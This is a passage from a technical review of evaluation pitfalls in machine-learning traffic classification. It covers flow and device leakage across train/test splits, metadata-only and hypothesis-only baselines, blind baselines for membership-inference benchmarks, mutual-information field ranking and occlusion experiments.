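Zhao and colleagues compared the two splits on six pre-trained models, using Lin and colleagues' data from 120 websites. Their per-packet split followed the original one. For the per-flow split, they assigned whole flows to training or testing at a ratio of seven to one. They then cut every website's training data to match the smallest class, which left 822 packets per website. The test set kept its natural proportions and had 553,994 packets.

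Each model consists of an encoder, which turns a packet into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier that turns the embedding into an answer. Zhao and colleagues trained every model in two ways. In the frozen version, they left the pre-trained encoder unchanged and trained only the classifier. In the fine-tuned version, they trained both parts on the labelled data, as earlier researchers had done. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

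| Model | Per-packet split, frozen | Per-packet split, fine-tuned | Per-flow split, frozen | Per-flow split, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 17.5 | 97.4 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| YaTC | 26.8 | 98.2 | 15.5 | 36.6 |
| NetMamba | 13.5 | 97.4 | 8.8 | 40.7 |
| TrafficFormer | 53.3 | 86.0 | 29.7 | 43.7 |
| netFound | 10.8 | 71.0 | 1.9 | 39.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 85.7 | 88.6 | 71.0 | 77.3 |

The fine-tuned versions of the five existing models lost between 31 and 69 points when the split changed. Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, which they designed to read packet headers and ignore the payload, lost 11 points.

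The training data changed along with the split, so these losses don't measure the effect of the leak alone. A per-packet split with the same 822 packets per website would have separated the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one. Training set size probably matters. When they tested ET-BERT on whole flows and went back to the original training set, which was larger and unbalanced, its score rose, but they don't say by how much.

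Better evidence is that ET-BERT dropped to 19.5% under the per-packet split when the counters and timestamps were randomised in the test data alone. A test-only change can hurt a model just by making its input look strange, but random sequence numbers look quite normal, since real ones also start at random. However, they no longer match the numbers in the training packets, so the drop is hard to explain unless the model was matching packets to flows.

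After retraining without these fields, ET-BERT still scores 52.2%, well above the 28.0% from the per-flow split. The larger training set may account for part of the gap. The TCP window size, the amount of data a machine is ready to receive, may also contribute. It often changes little within a connection, so it can act as a weaker flow identifier.

Changing the split mattered less for recognising 16 applications in ISCXVPN2016. Fine-tuned ET-BERT fell from 96.8% to 82.8% and NetMamba from 98.4% to 80.4%. Far more of that dataset's content is unencrypted, so a model has more information for classifying a new flow.

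### What pre-training contributed

Pre-training is supposed to produce embeddings that capture useful properties of traffic. If it does, a small classifier should score well on top of a frozen encoder. With its encoder frozen, ET-BERT reached only 10.9% under the per-flow split and 17.5% under the per-packet split, even though the per-packet split left sequence numbers available to exploit. Pre-training had evidently not encoded the sequence numbers in a form that a small classifier could use, so fine-tuning had to encode them that way.

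Zhao and colleagues also counted how many of each packet's five nearest neighbours (the packets with the most similar embeddings) came from the same website. With ET-BERT's frozen encoder, 71% of packets had none. That is poor but better than chance, which would give about 96% if the 120 websites were equally common. After fine-tuning, 97% of packets had all five neighbours from their own website.

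Packets from the same flow also come from the same website, so an encoder that groups packets by flow would get this second figure without recognising websites. A repeat of the check should exclude neighbours from the packet's own flow, so that any match comes from a different connection.

Zhao and colleagues called ET-BERT's pre-training mostly useless because the model reached 97.1% accuracy from random starting weights. That is fair for the benchmark Lin and colleagues used, where pre-training added 0.3 points. But pre-training had little room to help there, because almost any large network could get close to 100% by matching flows. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison under the per-flow split, where it would have been more informative.

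Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They split the data by flow, hid addresses and ports, and gave each model the first five packets of a flow. With a frozen encoder, ET-BERT had a macro-F1 of 11.5% on the 120 websites. A version with the same network design and training schedule that reads single bytes instead of two-byte units reached 48.9%. Another of their designs reached 58.8%.

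They attribute ET-BERT's weakness to its overlapping two-byte units. The bytes a, b, c, d become the units ab, bc and cd. If pre-training hides bc, b and c are still visible in ab and cd, so the network can often copy the answer without learning how neighbouring bytes relate. Because of this shortcut, the poor frozen scores are evidence against this way of pre-training more than against pre-training in general.

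A grouped split is still necessary when the encoder is frozen. Frozen TrafficFormer scored 53.3% when packets were split at random and 29.7% when no flow appeared in both the training and test sets, so even a frozen encoder can probably pass on flow identifiers if pre-training preserved them.

### High scores under a per-flow split

Some models do well even when no flow appears in both the training and test data. When Zhao and colleagues asked the models to classify whole flows rather than single packets, fine-tuned netFound reached 90.8% on the 120 websites, NetMamba 78.3% and YaTC 77.3%. The collapse of packet classification therefore does not rule out recognising websites in encrypted traffic. A flow shows the sizes, directions and timing of several packets, which a single packet cannot. NetFound uses up to 72 packets per flow, including their sizes and the intervals between them, and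 Zhao and colleagues attribute its success to this input and its complex architecture.

Liu and colleagues found another source of information in the same dataset. Its creators removed the client's opening message, but the first remaining packet in a flow can still contain the server's reply, which is partly readable. One of the models Liu and colleagues tested classified 90.4% of flows correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.1% when they shuffled the payload bytes of that first packet, but only to 89.0% when they shuffled the payloads of the other four packets instead. Almost all the useful payload information was therefore in the packet with the readable handshake.

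A per-flow split also doesn't stop a classifier from using addresses as a shortcut, because many flows go to the same server. When Liu and colleagues split by flow but left addresses and ports in the input, macro-F1 rose from 60.0% to 85.2% for ET-BERT and from 74.4% to 92.9% for YaTC.

Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, has the same problem. They present it as the only model with a useful representation of traffic, but it could read IP addresses, which they removed or disguised for ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and TrafficFormer. Without addresses, Pcap-Encoder's macro-F1 with a frozen encoder on the 120 websites fell from 63.7% to 13.0%, below TrafficFormer's 24.0%. Its advantage under the per-flow split came mostly from recognising servers, which does not show that it learned more about traffic than the other models did.

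### Varying what the two sides share

Comparing two splits usually changes several things at once, but *Shortcut in Generalization* describes experiments that vary one kind of sharing in small steps. In one, the researchers limited the number of packets per flow and measured the gap in scores between a random split of packets and a per-flow split. With one packet per flow, the gap was close to zero because no test packet shares a flow with a training packet. The gap grew as they added packets, reaching 17.8 points on ISCXVPN2016 and 4.3 points on USTC-TFC2016 with all packets included. This links the inflated score to repeated packets from the same flow, and suggests that anyone who must use a random split can guard against this by keeping one packet per flow.

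They also varied how many source addresses appeared in both training and test data. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33.3 points for a simple linear classifier and by 32.1 points for ET-BERT. When they masked hardware addresses, packet numbers from the capture file, IP addresses and ports, the same change in overlap added only about 8 points. So about three-quarters of the benefit of familiar sources came from readable identifiers. The remaining 8 points could come from fields they did not mask, such as sequence numbers, or from real similarities in how one machine's traffic behaves.

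Grouping flows by initiator, the machine that opened the connection, produced the largest drops in performance. All models in this comparison classified flows, and no flow appeared in both the training and test sets in any split.

| Dataset | Model | Macro-F1, flows split at random | Macro-F1, initiators kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 |
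| ISCXVPN2016 | NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Linear classifier | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | YaTC | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | NetMamba | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN2016, YaTC's lead over the linear classifier shrank from 28 points to about 4. Much of YaTC's advantage seems to have been specific to the machines in the recordings. The per-flow split that Zhao and colleagues recommend would not have revealed this, and newer work such as *NetCoFi* (2026) still uses that split as the main safeguard.

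### Choosing the grouping object

The right unit for grouping examples is whatever will be new when somebody uses the classifier, such as the flow if the claim is about new connections or the customer if it is about new customers.

| Grouping object | Cues that stop helping | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Sequence numbers, clock values unique to one connection | The classifier works on new connections between familiar machines |
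| Device or initiator | Client address, quirks of one operating system | It works on devices it has not met |
| User | One person's accounts and habits | It works for new users |
| Server | Server address, the server's handshake settings | It works when a service moves to new servers |
| Recording or day | Capture conditions, clock values, traces of a preprocessing script | It works on a fresh recording |

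Website data often also needs to be grouped by page visit, which is missing from this list. Opening a page can start many flows at once, and Zhao and colleagues labeled all of them with the website. Their per-flow split can therefore put flows from one visit in both the training and test sets, even though these flows come from the same client at the same time and may have similar network delays.

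The right way to split a dataset also depends on how it was made. Sharma and colleagues trained one model on two datasets, giving it only packet sizes, directions and timings. The first contains 75 recordings of 5G traffic, each of a single application. Macro-F1 was 0.992 when flows were split at random, but 0.567 when no recording was in both the training and test sets. The second is a month of traffic from a national backbone network, labelled by server name. Keeping days or clients apart, or testing on later traffic, made no difference there, with every score within about 0.001 of 0.780. Keeping servers apart lowered macro-F1 to 0.588.

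The 5G result also shows that masking addresses cannot replace grouping. The model's inputs contained no addresses, ports or sequence numbers, yet its score depended heavily on whether it had been trained on data from the same recording. Sharma and colleagues found that sizes and timings revealed the recording. A simple classifier using only these features identified it correctly 28 percentage points more often than one that always guessed the most common recording.

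They propose testing candidate splits before training the real model. An evaluator trains a separate small decision tree on each identifier, such as the server address, and scores it under each split. The evaluator then uses the split where every tree scores no better than always guessing the largest class. On the 5G data, a tree trained only on the recording's name scored 0.983 under a random split and 0.000 when no recording appeared in both the training and test sets.

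This check is quick and worth running, but the drop to zero is weaker evidence than it seems. A tree trained only on recording names cannot classify test recordings whose names are all new. Any correct grouped split will cause a tree that uses only the grouping key to fail, whether or not that key matters. Testing the other identifiers is more informative. With recordings kept apart, a tree that used only the server address still scored 0.765, compared with 0.056 for always guessing the largest class. By their own rule, Sharma and colleagues should have rejected this split, but they say the rule selects it. An evaluator could keep both recordings and servers apart if enough data remains.

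Mistakes in the code can also undo a grouped split. If a script groups packets by source address, the two directions of a flow have different sources and can end up on different sides of the split. One machine's sequence numbers match the other's acknowledgement numbers, so they still partly identify the flow on both sides. Sorting the two endpoints before building the key prevents this. The validation data needs the same grouping as the test data, because otherwise the evaluator will pick the model version that is best at recognising flows.

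### Why stricter splits are also harder

A stricter split can lower a classifier's score both by removing shortcuts and by making the task harder. A classifier trained on data from a device may have learned how that device really behaves, and a new device may differ in ways that could not be predicted from the training data. YaTC's 55-point drop when initiators were kept separate between training and test data is therefore closer to an upper limit on what recognising machines contributed than to an estimate of it.

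Grouping can also remove whole classes from one side of the split. Several applications in the 5G data had only one or two recordings. In one of Sharma and colleagues' splits, all traffic from the game Roblox was in the test set, while the training data for its category, "metaverse", came only from a different app, Zepeto. Six of the fifteen applications had no test data. The score of 0.567 therefore partly measures whether a model can recognise a category from an application it has never seen, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A grouped split needs at least two groups per class, and preferably many more.

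A dataset with many packets can contain few groups. After Liu and colleagues removed unencrypted flows from the VPN part of the ISCX data, they had 321,414 packets but only 966 flows. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* lists 183,251 packets for the file-transfer program SCP, spread over 26 combinations of ports and protocol. A test set with a tenth of these combinations would contain two or three, so the measured accuracy for SCP would depend mostly on which ones the random draw picked.

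An evaluator should repeat a grouped split with different random assignments, because the score can vary with the assignment. Across eight repetitions on the 5G data, the standard deviation of the macro-F1 was 0.038 when flows from the same recording were kept together and 0.001 when flows were split at random. Sharma and colleagues also warn against stopping at five repetitions, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they use to compare paired scores cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, however large the effect.

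The evaluator can control some of the added difficulty by giving both splits the same number of training samples and the same class balance, and by removing any class that is missing from one side. The evaluator can then mask the identifiers and compare the splits again to measure how much of the performance drop depended on reading them, as in the experiment with source addresses.

### Group leakage in other fields

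The same fault occurs wherever several samples come from one source. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews that documented leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. The total includes eight kinds of leakage, such as having no test set, so only some of the 294 papers had this particular fault. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the total a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews checked only the papers' text and not their code.

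They call this fault "nonindependence between training and test samples", and many researchers know it as group leakage. In one of their examples, a study claimed to predict gene mutations from images of tissue, but different images of the same patient appeared in training and testing, so the study did not test its claim on new patients. Proteins cause a similar problem because members of one family resemble each other. *Design Patterns for the Development and Implementation of Bioacoustic Deep Learning Recognizers* cites an earlier finding that many studies of animal sounds used the same recordings for training and testing, so a model could memorise the recordings without learning what a species sounds like.

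Kapoor and Narayanan do not count shared sources as leakage in one case, when the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. A phone that only has to recognise its owner's voice can fairly be tested on new recordings of the same owner. A traffic classifier for one office with a fixed set of computers is in a similar position. Putting different computers in the training and test sets would measure how well it handles unfamiliar computers, which it will never need to do.

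Their general remedy is block cross-validation, which divides the data into blocks that follow its dependencies and keeps each block on one side of the split. They add that this is hard when the dependencies are unknown. Patients come with names and proteins with known families, but two encrypted flows may share a cause that nobody recorded, such as a software update running in the background during a capture of a single application's traffic. An evaluator can group only by what the dataset's creators recorded, so a dataset stripped of addresses, times and file names for privacy may be impossible to split properly.

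## Testing what the visible metadata alone predicts

A grouped split stops a classifier from benefiting from identifiers specific to one source. A partial-input baseline tests more directly how much can be predicted without the hidden content. It is a classifier given only the part of the input that should not be enough for the task. If a model supposedly relies on ciphertext, the evaluator trains a simple classifier, such as a random forest, on headers, lengths and timing alone, and scores it on the same test data as the full model.

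If the baseline beats always guessing the largest class, the metadata predicts the label, so a shortcut is available. If it also scores close to the full model, the metadata could explain the full model's score without any patterns in the ciphertext. This doesn't prove that the full model uses the metadata, because the test doesn't examine how that model makes its predictions. A low baseline score proves even less, since another simple model might find a cue that this one missed.

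The baseline's inputs depend on what the classifier is claimed to use. If the claim is only that it recognises applications by packet sizes and timing, the baseline should leave out these two features and test addresses, ports and clock values.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

The method became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a system receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis. It must classify the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer.

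In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) hid the premises in ten datasets and trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs, the network was right 69.0% of the time, while always giving the most common answer was right 34.3% of the time. The network did better than the most common answer on six of the ten datasets. On one of them it reached 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences.

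Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. They traced the result to how crowd workers had written the data. Workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same strategies. They added a word like "nobody" or "no" to create a contradiction. They added a reason or purpose to create a neutral sentence, which also made it longer. They replaced specific words with general ones to create an entailment. The instructions had given "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

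Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that read both sentences. These models scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI items that the word-counting classifier had answered correctly, and 69% to 73% on the items it had got wrong. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the giveaways, but that is a stronger claim than the scores support. A model that used only the same word cues would score close to zero on the items the classifier got wrong. The full models scored around 70%, so they also used something else, most likely the premise. The items that the classifier answered correctly may also be easier, with fewer doubtful labels.

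Low scores are as easy to misread. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, DPR, tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Its hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can usually reject that sentence without seeing the premise, and Poliak and colleagues expected this format to suit their baseline especially well. The baseline scored 49.95%, the same as always giving one answer. The cue was almost certainly there, but a small network trained on 3,400 pairs could not use it.

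Evaluators can now use stronger baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only model on ELECTRA, a pre-trained transformer that encodes much about English before it is trained on hypotheses. Testing a model on only part of the input also works when the input includes an image. Gururangan and colleagues cite a study of models that pick out an object in a picture from a written description, some of which did well without the description.

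### Blind baselines for membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. People want to use it to detect copyrighted material or leaked test questions. An attack queries the model, for example to measure how well it predicts the text, and converts the result into a score. Researchers test attacks on texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"). If both groups come from the same distribution, the text alone gives no information about membership, so an attack can succeed only by getting information from the model.

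A blind baseline tests this assumption with a classifier that reads the text without querying the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran such baselines on eight published datasets, and the baselines beat the best reported attack on all eight. In the table, "members caught" is the share of members found when the attack wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%.

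| Dataset | Measure | Best attack (%) | Blind baseline (%) | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 | Dates and period vocabulary |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 | Vocabulary |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 | Period vocabulary |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 | Period vocabulary |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | Members caught at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 | No citations from 2022 or later |
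| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 | Topical words |
| LAION-MI | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 | Characters that translation software rarely produces |
| Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 | Format of the preface, such as links ending in .htm or .html |

In WikiMIA, the crudest case, members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and non-members are from 2023 or later, so a rule that only looks for the latest date in the text identifies 52.3% of members. LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images, was built far more carefully. The non-members' captions were translated into English to match the members', and a subset was then chosen in which the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. But a few of the members' original English captions contain a stray Russian letter, which translated captions hardly ever do. These captions are too rare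 to affect the average, but they are enough for an attacker to identify a few members with confidence.

The result also depends on which part of the input the baseline uses. *FiMMIA* (2025) trains shallow classifiers on simple features of the samples, including local image textures, and measures their AUC. It reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer benchmarks it tested, but little difference in LAION-MI. Das and colleagues had instead used the captions and looked for outliers.

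Some of the baseline's eight wins are less convincing than they look in the table. Two are by 0.3 points or less. BookMIA consists of short excerpts from books, which risks group leakage. When Das and colleagues split the data by author, their baseline fell to 80.3%, below the best attack's 88.0%. On Gutenberg, using the books' text without the preface, it identified 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the best attack. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild Gutenberg and the two one-month arXiv datasets because the originals were not public, so the baseline and attack scores for those three datasets come from different data.

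A high score is still weak evidence that the attacks work when the text alone is so predictive. But that doesn't show whether the attacks used these cues. Testing the attacks on data without the cues is a better way to find out.

Such data is hard to get. Das and colleagues recommended the Pile, a large text collection with an official test set, but some of the Pythia language models were trained on a version with duplicates removed only from the training part. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why later removing test documents that match the training data does not fix this. Suppose a rare document occurs twice. If both copies land in the training part, one is deleted. If both land in the test part, both survive, because neither has a match in the training data. Near-identical texts are then a sign of non-members. On some test sets cleaned in this way, a word-count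 classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by splitting the data according to when it was used in training. Pythia's developers shuffled the deduplicated data before training and saved copies of the model during training. The benchmark takes the copy from step 97,000 and counts data used before that step as members and data used after it as non-members. Because of the shuffle, the two groups have the same distribution. Four blind baselines, each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks did about the same, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of five sizes.

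This is good evidence that much of these attacks' earlier success came from differences in the data. It does not show that language models leak nothing, because with standard errors of about 0.013, the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. The benchmark paper also cites more recent work in which an attack that used much more compute succeeded.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried to match the two groups after the fact. For nine kinds of text used to train the OLMo 2 language models, they selected members with almost the same word frequencies as the non-members and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A word-count baseline then averaged an AUC of 0.50, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. On a deliberately mismatched version of the data, the AUCs of attacks that need no labelled examples shifted by up to 0.42. The matching was necessary because those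 attacks respond to differences between the groups.

It is less clear that the matching was sufficient. Shi and colleagues matched word frequencies, then checked the match with a classifier that sees only word counts, which the matching itself would cause to struggle. Their web data contains a cue that this check could not detect. OLMo 2's developers had kept web pages that scored at least 0.01811 on an automatic quality filter. Shi and colleagues took members from just above this threshold and non-members from just below it, to keep the groups similar in quality. Anyone who runs the filter on the texts can therefore separate the groups without querying the language model. The word-count baseline scored 0.49 on this data, with only 150 texts in each group for training and testing. The attacks probably don't use the filter's threshold either, but a baseline at chance does not prove that the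 text contains no cues to membership.

### Shallow baselines for encrypted traffic

Zhao and colleagues ran the equivalent test on packets from the 120 websites. They trained four standard models on header fields such as addresses, ports, sequence numbers, timestamps, window size and checksums, without the payload. No flow appeared in both the training and test data. XGBoost and LightGBM, like the random forest, combine many decision trees. The figures are macro-F1 scores in per cent.

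| Model | All header fields | Without IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Small neural network | 68.8 | 30.5 |

The random forest scored 78.0, beating all six pre-trained encoders on the same task, even though the encoders read the packets' bytes and had been fine-tuned. Pcap-Encoder came closest with 69.2, and the other five scored between 21.5 and 38.9. The random forest can also run on a laptop. In Zhao and colleagues' timing test on another task, it took 22 seconds to train and validate, and the encoders took between 2 and 500 times as long.

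However, the comparison is fair only to Pcap-Encoder, because the other five encoders had no usable IP addresses. Without addresses, the random forest drops to 39.4, close to TrafficFormer's 38.9. The winning baseline therefore depended on recognising servers, as Pcap-Encoder did. Some of the remaining 39.4 may also come from recognising servers. One of the fields is the time to live (TTL), which falls by one at every router the packet passes through and so partly indicates how far away the server is.

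Addresses mattered much less for classifying the 16 applications in ISCXVPN2016. The random forest scored 81.1 with them and 72.4 without. Even the lower score is higher than that of the best of the five encoders that had no usable addresses (ET-BERT, at 69.7), which makes a strong case for a simple model on this task.

Zhao and colleagues go further and say that the shallow models' results cast doubt on representation learning for traffic classification in general. But they ran these models only on single packets, so they did not show that a simple model could match netFound's high score on whole flows. Testing that would require a random forest trained on the sizes, directions and timing of all the packets netFound receives, because a baseline needs the same unit of data as the claim it tests.

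The small neural network did worst in both columns, although it had the same fields as the tree-based models. An evaluator who had tried only that network would have underestimated the headers' predictive power by about ten points. Trying several simple models takes little work, and the evaluator can report the best one as long as it is chosen on validation data rather than test data.

The full model may beat the best baseline only because it uses the metadata better, so a higher score is not enough to show that it uses the hidden content. Training the full model's architecture on the metadata alone gives a closer comparison, and Poliak and colleagues recommend this for language inference.

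### Ranking fields by how much they reveal

A baseline that reads fifty fields does not show which ones carry the label. An evaluator can instead score each field separately, without training a classifier. The usual score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a field's value reduces uncertainty about the label. For a field X and label Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))],

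where the sum runs over all combinations of values. Gururangan and colleagues used the logarithm in this formula, with some smoothing, to find each label's giveaway words. Mutual information is its average over the whole dataset.

Suppose half the packets are chat and half are video, and the TTL is 64 in 80% of the chat packets and 128 in 80% of the video packets. The TTL then carries 0.28 bits of information about the label. With two equally common classes, this value can range from 0 bits, for a field unrelated to the label, to 1 bit, for a field that determines it.

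Fields with many different values break this measure. If every packet has a unique serial number, each number occurs with only one label, so the serial number gets the full 1 bit even though it says nothing about new packets. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the score that the field would get on average if someone shuffled the labels:

AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]).

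Here E[I] is the average after shuffling, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before seeing its value. The serial number still gets 1 bit after shuffling, so its AMI is 0. A two-valued field that always matches the label gets an AMI of 1.

AMI can also underrate the very fields that matter here. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 packets from 100 flows of ten packets each, half of the flows are chat and half are video, and the client uses a different port for every flow. The port determines the label in this dataset, and under a random split of packets it would give a classifier nearly perfect accuracy. But with 100 equally common ports, H(X) is 6.6 bits, and dividing by it leaves an AMI of only about 0.14. The TTL in the earlier example ranks higher, with an AMI of 0.28, although it would give the right answer only 80% of the time.

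### BiasSeeker

BiasSeeker, the tool Wang and colleagues present in *Bias in the Shadows*, ranks packet fields by their AMI with the label. It extracts every field that the packet analyser tshark can read, converts the values to numbers and discards fields that hardly vary or only count packets. It then computes each remaining field's AMI packet by packet and passes the highest-scoring fields to a person, who decides whether each one has a sensible connection to the task and sorts the suspicious ones into three categories.

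| Category | Fields | Why a field is suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, server name | It names the source, or the dataset's creators used it for labelling | Knowledge of how the dataset was made |
| Relative artifacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | The raw value reflects the session, though differences between packets can be meaningful | Compare the AMI of raw and relative values |
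| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksums, TTL | It reflects network conditions more than the application | Compare its distribution in two environments |

For the last check, Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how much each field's distribution changed. The divergence was 2.36 for window size but only 0.06 for TCP data length. A classifier that learned typical window sizes on the first network could therefore fail on the second.

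The check on relative artifacts is less convincing. When Wang and colleagues replaced raw values with relative ones, AMI fell sharply in malware datasets, especially for timestamps. In VPN datasets, it changed little for sequence and acknowledgement numbers, and they concluded that these fields are not strong shortcuts there. But a raw sequence number takes a new value in almost every packet, so its AMI may be low even if its leading digits identify the flow well. Wang and colleagues bin the values of some numerical fields, but this helps only if the bins are narrow enough to separate flows. Ranking the leading digits as a separate field would be a better test.

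Across 19 public datasets of VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications, BiasSeeker consistently ranked addresses and ports near the top. The ranking of other fields depended on the task: hardware addresses and window size ranked high for malware, while sequence numbers, timestamps and readable parts of the TLS messages ranked high for encrypted applications. This variation is a good argument against deleting the same list of fields from every dataset.

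The ranking covers all 19 datasets, but Wang and colleagues checked it against classifiers on only six, using NetMamba and a decision tree. Blanking out addresses and ports lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations, by 1 to 11 percentage points. They say blanking out the server name also lowered accuracy, but in their results it raised accuracy in four of the twelve. Blanking out either of the other two categories raised accuracy in some combinations and lowered it in others. A high AMI thus correctly predicted that classifiers would do worse without the addresses, but it was a poor guide to much of the rest.

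### Fields that predict only in combination

Wang and colleagues defend their ranking by claiming that any field a model exploits must have positive mutual information with the label, and infer that shortcuts should appear near the top of the list. A label that depends on whether two random bits differ is a counterexample, because neither bit alone has any mutual information with the label. A careful recording plan can produce the same situation in real traffic.

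Suppose a lab records chat and video traffic on two laptops, in the morning and in the afternoon. The researchers don't want either the laptop or the time of day to give away the label, so they swap the laptops at noon:

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop 1 | Chat | Video |
| Laptop 2 | Video | Chat |

With equal amounts of traffic in each cell, half the packets from laptop 1 are chat and half are video, so the laptop alone has zero mutual information with the label. The same is true of the time of day, but the two together determine the label. If the TTL reveals the laptop and the timestamp reveals the time of day, a network that reads both can classify every packet without learning anything about chat or video.

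The label here is the exclusive-or of laptop and time of day. If A and B are independent random bits and Y is their exclusive-or, then

I(A; Y) = 0, I(B; Y) = 0, but I(A, B; Y) = I(A; Y) + I(B; Y | A) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

B determines Y when A is known, but B alone doesn't help predict Y. BiasSeeker would put both fields at the bottom of its list, so users would overlook them.

Real data is rarely balanced this perfectly. If the lab recorded slightly more chat than video on laptop 1, the TTL would have a small positive score and the claim would technically hold, but the field would still rank far below the top ten. Positive mutual information does not guarantee a high rank, so even a true version of the claim would not justify inspecting only the top of the list.

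A baseline trained on all the fields together can find such a combination, if the model is of the right kind. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each field, so on the laptop data it would do no better than guessing. A decision tree can represent the rule, but tree-growing methods usually pick each split by how much it improves the prediction on its own, and here the first split doesn't improve it. With many irrelevant fields, the tree may split on those instead. Scoring every pair of fields is more reliable and still practical, since 200 fields make 19,900 pairs. But if a recording plan rotates three conditions, there may be no pair that predicts the label, and 200 fields make about 1.3 million triples. Recording both applications on both laptops in both halves of the day would remove the combination from the data.

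## Removing or replacing parts of the input

An evaluator can learn what a classifier depends on by changing part of the input and scoring the classifier again, a method researchers call occlusion. Unlike a ranking of fields, occlusion can test the suspect model itself. The evaluator must choose which part to change, what to replace it with, and whether to retrain the model on the changed data. Any of these choices can affect the score as much as the suspected shortcut does.

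### Choosing a replacement

Deleting a field also shifts all the bytes after it and shortens the packet, so researchers usually overwrite the field's bytes in place. Wang and colleagues use zeros, random values, and relative values. Relative values keep the differences between packets but discard the starting value.

Overwriting a field with zeros is simple, but a model can still respond to the zeros. If only some packets have a timestamp, overwriting the timestamps with zeros still shows which packets had one. Real packets also almost never have an all-zero address, so a model trained on normal traffic may respond to the unusual address rather than to the loss of the original one.

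Random values look more natural, but the result depends on how often the evaluator draws a new one. Suppose the aim is to hide a server's address:

- With one random replacement for the whole dataset, the server simply gets a new name. A retrained classifier can learn the new address as easily as the old one.
- With one replacement per flow, the classifier can no longer recognise the server from one flow to the next. But all packets in a flow still share an address, so under a random split of packets the fake address identifies the flow.
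- With one replacement per packet, neither the server nor the flow is recognisable from this field.

An evaluator can also swap values between samples, which keeps each value realistic. Swapping values between classes makes the cues conflict. If the evaluator gives a chat packet the address of a video server and the model's answer changes to "video", the address outweighs the rest of the packet in the model's decision.

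Another field may still reveal information about the hidden one. The checksum in the IP header is a 16-bit sum over the whole header, including both addresses. If an evaluator randomises the addresses but leaves the old checksum, subtracting the other fields from it gives a 16-bit fingerprint of the original address pair. This arithmetic may be difficult for a neural network to learn, but recomputing or randomising the checksum removes the risk.

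### Ten classes and 348 training runs

Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran the largest set of occlusion experiments on encrypted traffic, with 348 training runs. They used ET-BERT and YaTC on ten randomly chosen classes from CipherSpectrum and ten from CSTNET-TLS1.3, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. They retrained the model for each occlusion. They also tested twelve input designs, including single packets, bursts of packets, the first bytes of a connection and five consecutive packets from anywhere in a connection.

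ET-BERT averaged 0.96 and YaTC 0.90 on unaltered data across both datasets and all twelve designs. When hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports were randomised, ET-BERT fell to 0.51 and YaTC to 0.62. Much of the original accuracy therefore depended on fields that identify the machines and programs involved.

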